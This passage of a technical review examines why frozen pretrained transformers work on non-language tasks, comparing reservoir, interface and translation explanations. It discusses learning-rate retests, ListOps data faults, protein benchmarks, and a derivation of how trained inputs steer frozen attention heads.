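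Lu and colleagues themselves compared frozen transformers to reservoirs and noted two differences. A classic reservoir is recurrent, so its output influences how it handles later inputs. A frozen transformer is not recurrent, and its input layer and position embeddings are trained. They also plotted the attention of random blocks on Bit XOR and found the same pattern as in GPT-2, but weaker.

Other researchers have put random layers into transformers. *Reservoir Transformers* (2020) describes networks with fixed random layers, including complete transformer layers with random attention, scattered among trained ones. These networks worked well "to a certain extent". *Frozen in Time* (2025) applies the idea to time series and freezes every second layer. It treats the frozen layers as generators of random features and the trained layers as readouts. It cites a theorem in which the approximation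 error shrinks with the square root of the number of features, so halving the error takes four times as many features.

These designs only partly support the view, because they train whole layers between the random ones. Lu and colleagues train a much smaller interface and leave all token mixing to the frozen part. The theorem also concerns networks that can be as wide as necessary, so it doesn't show that 768 numbers per token are enough.

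Rohin Shah's interpretation belongs to this family, since he attributes much of the original results to the transformer's inductive bias. This view does not easily explain the remaining gap, because if any reasonable weights will do, weights trained on language should have no advantage. A defender has to argue either that better training of the interface would close the gap or that default random weights are badly scaled, which invokes the first rival explanation.

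### Translation into language

On the third view, the frozen blocks still process language, as they were trained to do, and the trained input layer converts the new data into a text-like form. *MAGMA* (2021) describes a system that answers questions about pictures. Its aim is to "translate image features into language embeddings" that a language model can interpret without retraining. In *PAL*, Alex, Suharitdamrong and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to sound. They hypothesize that a recording of a barking dog should activate the features the model associates with the concept "dog". Some forecasting models go further and build their inputs from word embeddings.

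The argument for this view is that the input layer learns from gradients passed back through blocks trained only on text. Those blocks presumably produce their most useful outputs from vectors like the ones they saw in training, so optimizing the input layer should push new data towards such vectors.

Vectors can be "like text" in two senses. A photograph of a dog might produce vectors close to those for the word "dog", which would be translation in the ordinary sense because the photograph and the word share a meaning. Or the photograph's vectors might only have the scale and direction of text vectors, without corresponding to any words.

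### Pictures in a frozen language model

DeepMind's system Frozen was an early test of the idea. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues fixed the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model and trained an image network from scratch on about three million captioned pictures. The image network turns each picture into two vectors the size of word embeddings, which go in front of the caption. It is trained to reduce the language model's error in predicting the caption, using gradients passed back through the frozen model.

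They then asked the model questions about new pictures from the VQAv2 dataset. A blind version, which they trained on blacked-out images, shows how often a plausible guess is right.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 38.2% |
| Blind version | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Language model fine-tuned as well | 24.0% | 29.2% |
| Everything trained from scratch | 0.0% | 0.0% |

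Seeing the picture adds only 3 to 5 points, so most of the score comes from the language model's ability to predict a likely answer. But the system seems to connect pictures with knowledge from text. The captions had general words in place of names, so any facts about named people had to come from text. In one selected example, Frozen names the Wright brothers when asked who invented the airplane in a picture. On questions that need outside knowledge, it scored 12.6% with four examples, compared with 6.6% for a version with a smaller language model.

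When the whole image network is trained, we can't tell how much of the translation happens there. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues therefore froze the image network too in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), and trained only a single linear layer between it and GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. They compared image networks with different exposure to language. CLIP learned to match images with captions, NF-ResNet-50 to sort images into labelled classes, and BEIT to fill in hidden parts of images without labels. The caption score below (CIDEr-D) rises as a caption shares more informative phrases with human-written ones.

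| Frozen image network | Language in its training | Caption score on COCO | Questions, four examples | Animal named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | captions | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | class labels | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| BEIT | none | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | none | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| No image | – | – | 37.0% | – |

Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map from CLIP did better on captions than a version of MAGMA they trained for comparison, which also tunes the image network and adds trained parts to the language model. BEIT and GPT-J never shared any data, yet a linear map between them produces far better captions than one from a random image network. A linear layer can rotate, stretch and combine directions but can't recognise an animal, so the two networks must already arrange some of what they represent in similar ways.

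The similarity seems to be coarse. With BEIT, GPT-J often named the wrong animal, and it answered questions less accurately than with no picture. Merullo and colleagues found that the wrong animals were close to the right ones in a taxonomy of words, with an average similarity of about 0.8 for all three trained networks. But any two animals are fairly close in such a taxonomy, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The caption score rose to 51.0 when they used a BEIT that had also learned to classify images, so training on human categories clearly makes the map much easier to learn.

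Later work supports the idea that separately trained networks have something in common. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models predict each other's representations best in their middle and later layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that the two agree approximately up to a rotation, which a linear layer could learn. For vision networks trained without labels, however, the agreement it measured through an added classifier was 0.140, and this rose to 0.174 in a control where the networks' blocks had random weights. Agreement measured this way can evidently come from the classifier and its labels.

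### Where the translation happens

If the trained map translated pictures into words, its outputs should lie near the embeddings of words that describe the picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) tested this for BEIT and GPT-J. The researchers found the five tokens nearest to each projected image vector and used CLIP to score how well these described the picture. The projected vectors scored 19.17 and random vectors 19.22, while GPT-J's captions scored 23.62.

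They concluded that the translation happens inside GPT-J, and found individual units in its feed-forward layers that respond to a kind of object and raise the probability of matching words. One unit in layer 14 detects horses. Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring units, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of the caption's main noun by 80% on average, while switching off as many random units from the same layers had little effect. Part of this drop is expected, because they chose the units for their estimated effect on that very word. The units also respond to the right part of the picture more reliably than random ones do, which is better evidence. But feed-forward layers process one token at a time, so these units don't show whether frozen attention does anything general.

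A newer method suggests that the map does some of the translation after all. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argued in *LatentLens* that image tokens shouldn't be compared with single-word embeddings. They ran about three million picture captions through the language model and stored its internal state for each word in its sentence. They then found the stored states closest to each image token and used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five nearest words fitted that part of the picture or something related to it.

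On average across 15 models, 68% of image tokens had a fitting description, compared with 32% using input embeddings and 24% using the model's output vocabulary. In nine of the models, Krojer and colleagues trained only the map between the frozen image network and the frozen language model. The result also held with a linear map, and with DINOv2, an image network trained without text. Image tokens entering the language model most resembled text representations from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. A map can therefore produce the meaning of a word in context without producing the word's own embedding, which would explain the negative result of Schwettmann and colleagues.

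The 68% probably overstates the method's success slightly. All the candidate words come from picture captions, so a random candidate is more likely to fit a photograph than a random word from the whole vocabulary would be. The judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that their captions may influence the result, and that they did not test whether these text-like states affect what the model does.

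Two other recent studies find early alignment. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that image vectors already partly match the language model's input embeddings. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), Wybitul, Rando and colleagues started from a text concept such as "Jupiter" and generated an image whose internal state in Gemma 3 matched it. At layer 1, more than half of the images for animals, activities or seasons showed recognisable features. But Google trained Gemma 3 on images as well as text, so we can't infer from this result what a text-only model would do.

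### Evidence against a full translation

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, tested whether a frozen language model processes other data as a kind of foreign language. They fed images, video and sound through a trained map into Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model. The resulting tokens stayed clearly separate from text tokens at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity between these tokens and text was only about 0.1 in the residual stream, the running total that the blocks add to, and about 0.45 right after self-attention, inside the blocks.

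Shukor and Cord conclude that "complete translation" does not occur and that the architecture is the main reason frozen models can handle new data. They also found that the models use much the same weights for different kinds of data, with an overlap of about two thirds between the most important weights for images and for sound. But their measure of importance includes the size of each weight, which is the same for all inputs, so considerable overlap is guaranteed. Their case for the architecture is also indirect, because their main analyses use pretrained models and so can't show what the same architecture would do without pretraining.

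The separation they found is compatible with the results of Krojer and colleagues, because an image token can point in a very different direction from text on average and still be closer to a fitting word than to an unfitting one.

Image tokens also change little on their way through the network. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, copied image states from layers 2–4 of PaliGemma, an 18-layer model, into layers 15–17, and this barely altered the predictions. If the blocks were reading pictures as sentences, one would expect them to transform image tokens much as they transform words. It looks more as if the text tokens collect information from image tokens that arrive nearly finished. (PaliGemma's language part also trained on images, so the result may not carry over to frozen models, though Krojer and colleagues and Shukor and Cord saw similarly small changes.)

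Image tokens also don't have to merge with the text tokens. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compares ways of connecting images to a language model. Image tokens that enter at the input gradually merge with the text tokens, but those that enter separately at each layer stay apart from them throughout.

A study of molecules shows that good scaling can look like translation. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?*, inserted vectors from a chemistry model into Llama 3.1 70B without training anything. The prompt contained twenty molecules with known values, and the model had to estimate the value for another. On one solubility dataset, the typical error was 1.69 with a random projection, worse than the 1.41 with noise. It fell to 1.19 when they shifted and rescaled each dimension to match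 the embeddings of written chemical formulas, close to the 1.16 for the formulas themselves. This adjustment makes the vectors statistically similar to text but doesn't match any molecule with its name. On a second solubility dataset, the same adjustment did no better than noise.

### Why captions don't settle the question

In all the image experiments above, the language model outputs words. The map is trained to produce vectors that lead the model to output a word such as "horse", so it is unsurprising if the vectors come to resemble text about horses. Lu and colleagues instead used a new output layer and arbitrary numbers as labels. Calling class 3 "cat" or "blue" would not change training, so the loss does not favour vectors that resemble text.

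The inputs also differ. An image network such as CLIP has already recognised the object before the language model receives its input. In Lu and colleagues' design, a linear layer receives only a few pixels, 50 bits or one amino acid at a time. It could perhaps map a blue patch to something like "blue", but no word corresponds to a random string of bits, and the frozen blocks still have to compare the tokens. The puzzles that Yun and colleagues gave to LLaMA2 are an intermediate case, since the answers were words but the trained vectors worked far better than accurate captions.

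Captioning also rules out the most useful control, a frozen language model with random weights. With its output layer frozen too, that model can't write a sentence, however it processes the picture. Its failure wouldn't show whether random attention could have combined the image tokens well enough for a classifier. To test the translation explanation on tasks like Bit Memory, researchers would have to look for text-like states in a model trained on those tasks, then remove the resemblance to text and see whether accuracy falls.

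### What each view predicts

The table shows the results we should expect from five tests if each view were the main explanation. "Procedural data" are meaningless sequences generated by a simple program or formal grammar. Ablating a head means setting its output to zero to see how much performance falls.

| Test | General computation | Better-conditioned weights | Architecture and interface | Translation |
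|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen random control | Clearly worse where the task needs a learned operation | Worse or slower to train | About as good with a well-trained interface | Much worse |
| Random weights with matched statistics | Still worse | Recover most of the advantage | About as good as other reasonable random weights | Still much worse |
| Pretraining on procedural data | Helps if the data require the same operations | Helps if the weights end up with similar scale and structure | Makes little difference | Helps little, as the blocks have learned no language |
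| Ablation of single heads | A few heads matter, and do the same job on text | Damage is spread out and unrelated to the heads' role in text | Damage resembles that in random blocks | The heads that matter also handle related words |
| Check for text-like internal states | Not required, though the format may be similar | Not required | Not required | Present, and accuracy falls without them |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The architecture can account for most of the accuracy and something learned from text for the rest, which is how Lu and colleagues interpret their results. Good scaling is also compatible with the reservoir explanation, because random attention spread evenly over a thousand tokens makes a poor reservoir.

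The general computation and translation explanations overlap, because a head that learned to match tokens in text works on new data only if the input layer places that data along the directions the head compares. The new tokens would then look somewhat like text, even if they shared no meaning with any word. Anyone checking for text-like states therefore also has to check whether the nearest words fit the data. Experiments with blocks trained only on procedural data separate the two explanations more clearly, because those blocks have no word meanings to translate into.

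The right explanation may also differ between tasks. Frozen GPT-2 might retrieve bits using a matching operation it learned from text, but classify photographs mostly through its interface. GPT-J might caption pictures using information about animals that it learned from text.

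## Does a frozen model keep up with a trained one?

The frozen GPT-2 in the original study performed almost as well as transformers with all their weights trained, but nearly every run used the same learning rate, which controls how far each weight moves at each training step. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the seven tasks, choosing a learning rate separately for each model, and the frozen model performed worse than the trained one on all four. They call the original result "an artefact of not tuning the learning rates".

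Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, or 0.0001 for the homology task. Their released code has no validation set, the data that researchers normally hold back to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

### The retest

Rothermel and colleagues compared four versions of the 12-layer GPT-2, in which the blocks were either pretrained or random and either frozen or trained. For each version and task, they tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and ran three random seeds. They set aside 10,000 training images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 for validation and used the validation set that comes with ListOps. They chose the learning rate and the stopping point based on validation accuracy.

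They left out the bit tasks, which transformers had already solved perfectly, and homology, which the released code did not yet support. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the standard error over the three seeds.

| Blocks | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 ± 0.3 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 61.8 ± 0.2 | 44.2 ± 0.3 |
| Pretrained, frozen | 46.1 ± 0.3 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 66.3 ± 0.0 | 54.7 ± 1.4 |
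| Random, then trained | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 98.7 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.7 |
| Pretrained, then trained | 56.3 ± 0.9 | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 77.7 ± 0.1 | 67.8 ± 0.3 |

The frozen pretrained model trails one trained from scratch by 11.5 points on ListOps and CIFAR-10, 7.3 on CIFAR-10 LRA and 0.2 on MNIST. A bigger frozen model doesn't obviously close the gap. The original study's 36-layer frozen model reached 72.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.8% for a 12-layer model trained from scratch, although tuning might have raised the frozen model's score a little.

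The frozen model can't fit its training images well. On CIFAR-10, it classifies 67.8% of them correctly at the end of training, compared with 98.7% for the fine-tuned model. More training would probably not help, because its test accuracy had already fallen slightly below its peak.

Freezing doesn't save training steps either. On CIFAR-10, the frozen pretrained model took 380,000 steps to reach its best accuracy. A model trained from scratch reached the same accuracy in 70,000 steps, and a fine-tuned one in 43,000. The frozen random model never matched the frozen pretrained model's best accuracy on any task. Each step takes somewhat less compute when the blocks are frozen, but gradients still have to pass through them, so the saving is far too small to make up for five times as many steps.

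### How one learning rate reversed the ranking

The original learning rate of 0.001 is just below the point where the accuracy of fully trained models collapses. Rothermel and colleagues report that a lower rate would have reversed the ranking of frozen and trained models on all four tasks. On ListOps, which is especially sensitive to the learning rate, the four versions rank in a different order at each rate they tested between 0.00001 and 0.001.

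Part of the reason is probably the optimizer. Both groups used Adam, which rescales gradients so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large or small its gradient is. GPT-2's random weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a step of 0.001 changes a typical weight by about 5%. Full training does this to all 85 million weights in the blocks at once. Layer-norm gains start at 1 in a new network, and the same step changes them by only 0.1%. A rate that suits the interface can therefore be far too high for the blocks. (Neither group tested this explanation.)

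Lu and colleagues also trained the feed-forward layers, the attention layers or both. They kept the learning rate unchanged, which they acknowledged was suboptimal. Asterisks mark runs that diverged, with scores taken from before the divergence. All versions solved both bit tasks.

| Trained besides the interface | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA | Homology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 98.0% | 68.2% | 38.6% | 12.7% |
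| Feed-forward layers | 36.0% | 98.3% | 76.6% | 38.2% | 13.1% |
| Attention layers | 36.8% | 89.0%* | 47.7%* | 23.0% | 10.9% |
| Both | 35.8% | 93.1%* | 32.9% | 21.0% | 10.5% |

The last row of the table shows full fine-tuning, which reached 32.9% on CIFAR-10 and 21.0% on CIFAR-10 LRA at the original learning rate. In the retest, the same treatment reached 77.7% and 67.8%. Neither of the original runs has an asterisk, but both clearly failed. Anyone reading this table without the retest would conclude that training the attention layers lowers accuracy.

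In the second row, GPT-2 with all attention frozen and the feed-forward layers trained reached 76.6% on CIFAR-10, about a point below the fully trained models in the retest. When Lu and colleagues also trained the last attention layer, it reached 80.0%, higher than any CIFAR-10 score in the retest. This doesn't show that partial training beats full training, because the 80.0% run wasn't repeated and the original code held back no training images for validation. But most of the frozen model's shortfall on CIFAR-10 seems to come from freezing the feed-forward layers.

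This doesn't hold on CIFAR-10 LRA, which depends much more on token mixing. Training the feed-forward layers made no difference there. Lu and colleagues didn't report a version with random frozen attention and trained feed-forward layers, so pretraining on text may have contributed little to the 76.6%.

### The fault in ListOps

The ListOps results have a separate problem, because the input expressions were incomplete. Expressions in this task have at least 500 tokens, so the 512-token limit cut off the end of all but the shortest. The tokenizer also kept only letters and digits, which removed the closing brackets.

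Closing brackets show where an inner list ends. [MAX 4 [MIN 7 3] 6] equals 6, but moving the 6 into the inner list, as in [MAX 4 [MIN 7 3 6]], gives 4. Without closing brackets, the model receives the same sequence of operators and digits in both cases, so the input doesn't determine which answer is correct.

Rothermel and colleagues restored the brackets and extended the input to 2,000 tokens, which they could do because every version trains its own position embeddings. The frozen pretrained model's score rose from 38.4% to 46.1%. Some of this gain comes from tuning the learning rate, but they did not measure how much.

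The original tie on ListOps, 38.4% for frozen GPT-2 and 38% for the trained transformer, now looks like a coincidence caused by damaged data. Very different models, including BERT, GPT-2 with random blocks and GPT-2 with all weights trained, had scored between 34% and 39%. We would expect this if models could reach the high thirties by guessing from partial information but could not get much higher. The trained transformer's score came from *Long Range Arena*, whose code had the same faults until shortly before the retest, so those faults may have affected that score too.

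The depth tests are also weaker evidence than they seemed. If scores on the damaged input could not rise above the high thirties, two pretrained blocks could get close to that limit, as they did at 36%, and still do much worse than twelve blocks on intact expressions. The comparison with two random blocks, which scored 16%, is more reliable because both networks received the same damaged input. Rothermel and colleagues did not repeat these tests.

 

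The fast convergence on ListOps is also doubtful. The frozen model originally converged in only about 2,000 steps, but on the repaired data it took 190,000 to reach its best accuracy. The two runs used different settings, but a gap this large suggests the model converged quickly in the original run because it had learned a shortcut.

### What survived

The retest did not support the claim that a frozen language model matches a trained network. Pretrained blocks still did better than random ones, but the size of this advantage changed a great deal. The table gives the advantage in percentage points.

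| Comparison of pretrained with random | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, original rate | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Frozen, tuned rates | 7.2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| All weights trained, tuned rates | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 5.8 |

Tuning the learning rate raises the frozen random network's accuracy on MNIST from 91.7% to 98.0%, which almost eliminates the pretrained network's advantage. Lu and colleagues had used MNIST to argue that architecture alone isn't enough.

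On CIFAR-10 LRA the advantage is four times as large as before, which fits the idea that pretrained attention mixes tokens better. But tuning matters here at least as much as pretraining. The tuned random blocks score 44.2%, while the untuned pretrained blocks in the original study scored 38.6%.

On ListOps, pretraining closes 39% of the gap between a frozen random model and a model trained from scratch. It closes 28% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on CIFAR-10 LRA. So the pretrained blocks help on new data, but most of the gap remains on ListOps and CIFAR-10.

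When all weights are trained, pretraining on text clearly helps only on CIFAR-10 LRA. The lead there is 4.8 points in the text of Rothermel and colleagues' paper but 5.8 in their table. The gain on MNIST is small, and the differences on the other two tasks are within the noise. On CIFAR-10 LRA, the fine-tuned model also classifies more of its training images correctly, 91.0% against 74.1% for the model trained from scratch. It may start with useful operations, or its weights may just be easier to optimise. The retest can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no control with matched weight statistics.

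### Proteins

The retest does not affect the result for homology, the one task where freezing might really help. Lu and colleagues had already lowered the learning rate here, which makes a collapse less likely, and the frozen model still scored 12.7% against 10.5% for full fine-tuning. The training set has only 12,312 proteins for 1,195 folds, about ten per fold, so a network with 124 million trainable weights could easily overfit. But the 2.2-point gap amounts to only about 16 of the 718 test proteins, and nobody tried a range of learning rates.

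A score of 12.7% is also not far above what a model can get without using the order of the amino acids. The simplest baseline of Rao and colleagues averages a protein's amino acids, with weights that depend only on their type, and passes the average to a small classifier. This baseline and their transformer trained from scratch both score 9%, so the "fully trained" network that frozen GPT-2 beat had apparently learned little beyond the proportions of amino acids in each protein.

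Networks pretrained on proteins do far better. Rao and colleagues pretrained theirs on about 32 million unlabelled protein sequences, then trained all the weights on the folds. In *HyPLM Technical Report* (2026), Lin, Zhou and Zhou of Tencent tested newer protein models in a setup closer to the frozen design. They froze each model, averaged its output over the protein and trained only a linear classifier.

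| Model | Pretrained on | Trained on the folds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of amino acids | nothing | small classifier | 9% |
| GPT-2, random blocks | nothing | interface | 9.3% |
| GPT-2 | web text | interface | 12.7% |
| Transformer, 38 million weights | proteins | all weights | 21% |
| LSTM | proteins | all weights | 26% |
| ESM C, 600 million weights | proteins | linear classifier | 34.5% |
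| ESM-2, 650 million weights | proteins | linear classifier | 37.3% |
| ESM3-open, 1.4 billion weights | proteins and their structures | linear classifier | 40.8% |

The last three scores are only roughly comparable with the others because Lin and colleagues also used validation data to pick the best of six layers for each model. The gap is still very large, with GPT-2 scoring 2% when only its output layer is trained. Some of that gap comes from the input layer, which was random in GPT-2 but already fits amino acids in a protein model. The best of these networks only about equals the 41% reached by DeepSF, an older system that compares a protein with its relatives.

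Frozen text models may still perform general computation even though they do worse than protein models on protein tasks. Protein models are trained on the sequences evolution produces, and no general skill at comparing tokens could supply that knowledge. The comparison does weaken the practical case for reusing text models on proteins, because developers who lack labelled proteins can pretrain on unlabelled ones, which aren't scarce.

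Freezing lowers performance on some tasks even for models pretrained on the right kind of data. *PEER* (2022), a benchmark of protein tasks, compares frozen and fine-tuned versions of ESM-1b, another protein model. Freezing the model reduces the rank correlation between predicted and measured brightness for mutants of a fluorescent protein from 0.68 to 0.43. The frozen version is slightly better at predicting where in the cell a protein is found, with 79.8% accuracy against 78.1%.

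### English models reused for proteins

Some researchers have continued to adapt English models to proteins. *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Antibody Sequence Infilling* (2022) describes a version of BERT that fills in missing stretches of antibody sequences. One trained matrix maps amino acids to English tokens, and the reverse mapping turns the output back into amino acids.

*Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Protein Sequence Representation Learning* (Vinod, Chen and Das, 2023) uses a frozen BERT for prediction. The method represents each of the 20 amino acids as a weighted sum of a few English word embeddings and trains only the weights. It also reuses the model's output classes from its English task. For example, a BERT that classifies sentences as positive or negative is used to classify proteins as toxic or non-toxic.

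Vinod, Chen and Das (2023) report that a reprogrammed BERT scored 96.1% on toxicity, compared with 93.7% for a model pretrained on proteins, and 84.1% against 80.1% on secondary structure, the local shape around each amino acid. They claim higher accuracy than the baselines on every task, but on homology the reprogrammed BERT scored 24.1%, below both the protein-pretrained baseline (26.5%) and an LSTM trained from scratch (24.5%). In the 2025 journal version, which has the same title, they claim higher or similar accuracy on six of eight tasks, but still list homology among the improvements.

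The 24.1% score is nearly twice that of frozen GPT-2 on the same task, but the test proteins may be different. The 2023 version describes splitting 13,048 proteins into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and 13,048 is exactly the combined size of Rao and colleagues' training and validation sets. Such a split could put close relatives of the training proteins into the test set, which the original benchmark was designed to prevent. The LSTM's score also suggests a different test set, since an LSTM trained from scratch got only 12% on the original one. However, the journal version states that all splits follow the earlier benchmarks.

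Vinod and colleagues also did not report results for a BERT with random weights, so it is unclear whether their method works because BERT learned something from English that applies to proteins, or because the trained sums and a large fixed network are enough for these tasks.

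## How much the trained interface does by itself

A frozen model's score depends on both its blocks and the interface trained around them. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues trained the interface in stages, once with GPT-2's pretrained blocks and once with random ones. They started with only the output layer, then added the layer norms, the input layer and the position embeddings. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 25% to 68% with the pretrained blocks and from 20% to 62% with the random ones. Training the rest of the interface therefore added 43 points with pretrained blocks and 42 with random ones, while pretraining added 5 points at the first stage and 6 at the last.

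### Training one part at a time

Each cell below gives the pretrained model's accuracy followed by the random model's, in percent. In each column, the parts listed in the columns to its left are also trained. All scores use the original learning rates, which were tuned only for homology.

| Task | Guessing | Output only | + layer norms | + input | + positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit Memory | 75 | 76 / 75 | 94 / 75 | 100 / 75 | 100 / 76 |
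| Bit XOR | 50 | 56 / 50 | 98 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| ListOps | about 17 | 15 / 17 | 36 / 35 | 36 / 36 | 38 / 37 |
| MNIST | 10 | 23 / 25 | 96 / 83 | 98 / 92 | 98 / 92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 25 / 20 | 54 / 46 | 60 / 56 | 68 / 62 |
| CIFAR-10 LRA | 10 | 17 / 11 | 39 / 34 | 39 / 36 | 39 / 36 |
| Homology | 0.08 | 2 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 9 | 13 / 9 |

With only the output layer trained, both models are close to guessing on most tasks. When the layer norms are trained too, the only result still close to guessing is Bit Memory with random blocks. On Bit XOR, random blocks then get every bit right, so random attention must be combining the right tokens.

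On CIFAR-10, the random model at this stage has about 44,500 trained weights, in its layer norms and output layer. Its improvement over guessing is already 62% of what GPT-2 achieves with its full interface. The figure is 83% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 LRA, and 86% on ListOps.

Some of these scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The random model's final 92% on MNIST and 9% on homology only match very simple baselines, and its ListOps score comes from the damaged expressions. The random model also scores 37% on ListOps here but 34.3% in the main comparison, in what should be the same setup. That difference is most of the 4-point advantage pretraining appeared to have on this task.

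Each part's contribution also depends on the order in which the parts are added. Lu and colleagues also trained the output layer with each part individually.

| Trained with the output layer | Bit Memory | Bit XOR | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA | Homology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 98 / 75 | 72 / 51 | 17 / 17 | 85 / 28 | 53 / 24 | 22 / 16 | 8 / 2 |
| Positions | 93 / 75 | 84 / 59 | 35 / 18 | 93 / 34 | 38 / 21 | 30 / 12 | 8 / 6 |
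| Layer norms | 94 / 75 | 98 / 100 | 36 / 35 | 96 / 83 | 54 / 46 | 39 / 34 | 9 / 9 |

On CIFAR-10 with pretrained blocks, training the input layer alone adds 28 points and training the layer norms alone adds 29, but training both adds only 35. Their gains partly overlap, so it would be wrong to attribute half of the score to layer norm.

Pretraining matters far more when the layer norms stay frozen. With a trained input layer and frozen layer norms, pretrained blocks outscore random ones by 57 points on MNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10. Training the layer norms instead of the input layer reduces these leads to 13 and 8. Unlike pretrained blocks, random blocks seem to need their layer-norm gains adjusted before they respond to a change of input. This may be because the random weights have a poor scale that the gains can correct. It may also be because GPT-2's heads already perform useful operations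 and only need suitable inputs.

One result contradicts this pattern. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues froze the layer norms and, by their description, trained only the input and output layers. The pretrained model scored 61.5% and the random one 55.0%, compared with 53% and 24% in the table above. They may have trained the position embeddings there too. In that case, training the layer norms adds only 6.7 points to either model when they are the last part added, and random blocks can score fairly well without it. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

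### How trained inputs steer frozen attention

The derivation below does not come from a published source. It covers one head in the first layer and omits bias terms and the normalisation step.

Token i enters the first block as E xᵢ + pᵢ, where xᵢ is the raw input, E the trained input matrix and pᵢ the trained position vector. Write M for W_QᵀW_K, the product of the head's frozen query and key matrices. The logit between tokens i and j is

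(E xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ M (E xⱼ + pⱼ) / 8

where 8 is the square root of the head's length, 64. M is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because W_Q and W_K have only 64 rows each. Multiplying out gives one term that depends only on content, one that depends only on position, and two mixed terms.

The position term is pᵢᵀ M pⱼ / 8, which is the same for every input. Suppose we want it to equal aᵢ · bⱼ / 8, where each position has a query vector a and a key vector b of our choice, both of length 64. Any table of scores with rank up to 64 can take this form. The position vectors then have to satisfy

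W_Q pᵢ = aᵢ and W_K pᵢ = bᵢ

For each position, these are 128 linear equations in 768 unknowns. They have a solution whenever the 128 rows of the two matrices are linearly independent, which holds with probability one for random weights. Trained position vectors can therefore give the head any positional pattern of rank up to 64, leaving 640 of the 768 dimensions free.

None of this depends on what the blocks learned from text. A pretrained head could even be less flexible than a random one. If it compares tokens by similarity, W_Q and W_K may project them onto nearly the same directions, so a token's query and key can't vary independently. If the two matrices are equal, token i must score token j exactly as j scores i.

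Bit XOR needs a very simple attention pattern. If the ten tokens are numbered from 1 to 10, the answer at position k + 5 depends on bits k and k + 5. Five orthogonal unit vectors, u₁ to u₅, can encode these pairs. Both positions in pair k have the code uₖ in their queries and keys, scaled to give matching tokens a logit of s. All other logits are 0. This pattern is symmetric and has rank five, so even the least flexible pretrained head can produce it.

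The last token sees ten tokens, two of which match, so the pair receives

2eˢ / (2eˢ + 8)

of the attention. Uniform attention would give it 20%. A logit of 0.3 raises this only to 25%, and a logit of 4.8 raises it to 97%.

Each bit enters as a single number, so E is a single vector. Training can place it in the 640 free dimensions, where the bits don't affect the logits but still pass through the value matrix. The head then outputs the average of the two bits. If we code the bits as +1 and −1, the average is 0 exactly when they differ. A linear readout can't single out this middle value, but the output layer can do so using nonlinear features from the frozen feed-forward layer.

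Lu and colleagues also solved a version with strings of 256 bits. 64 dimensions can't hold enough codes at right angles for this, but nearly right angles are sufficient. With random codes and a matching logit of 12, a pair would still receive about 99.5% of the attention among 512 tokens on average.

Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, prove that with suitable fixed query and key matrices, changing only the input can approximate any attention pattern in which each token attends to a few others, including under a causal mask. The required head dimension grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Their construction divides each input vector into a query part and a key part. But they design the fixed matrices for this proof rather than taking them from a trained model, and at 512 tokens their guarantee requires a head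 dimension in the thousands.

The same method works for content. In Bit Memory, each token holds 50 bits, so E has 50 columns. If training makes W_Q E and W_K E equal to the same matrix A, whose columns have length one and stand at right angles, the content term becomes

xᵢᵀ Aᵀ A xⱼ / 8 = xᵢ · xⱼ / 8

This is similarity matching, the operation the task requires, in a head with random weights. So the failure of random blocks to get past 76% can't be due to random attention being unable to match tokens. More likely, training didn't find the solution, since random weights with GPT-2's mean and standard deviation did reach 100%.

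In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that a single random attention head can approximate any function in a broad class (Hölder functions, which can't change too abruptly) if enough chosen vectors are placed in front of its input. Each vector is the solution to a small linear system that fixes its logit with any query and the value it contributes. The head then outputs an average of known answers, weighted towards those for nearby inputs. The theorem doesn't cover Lu and colleagues' interface, which adds no tokens.

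### Why the layer norms matter

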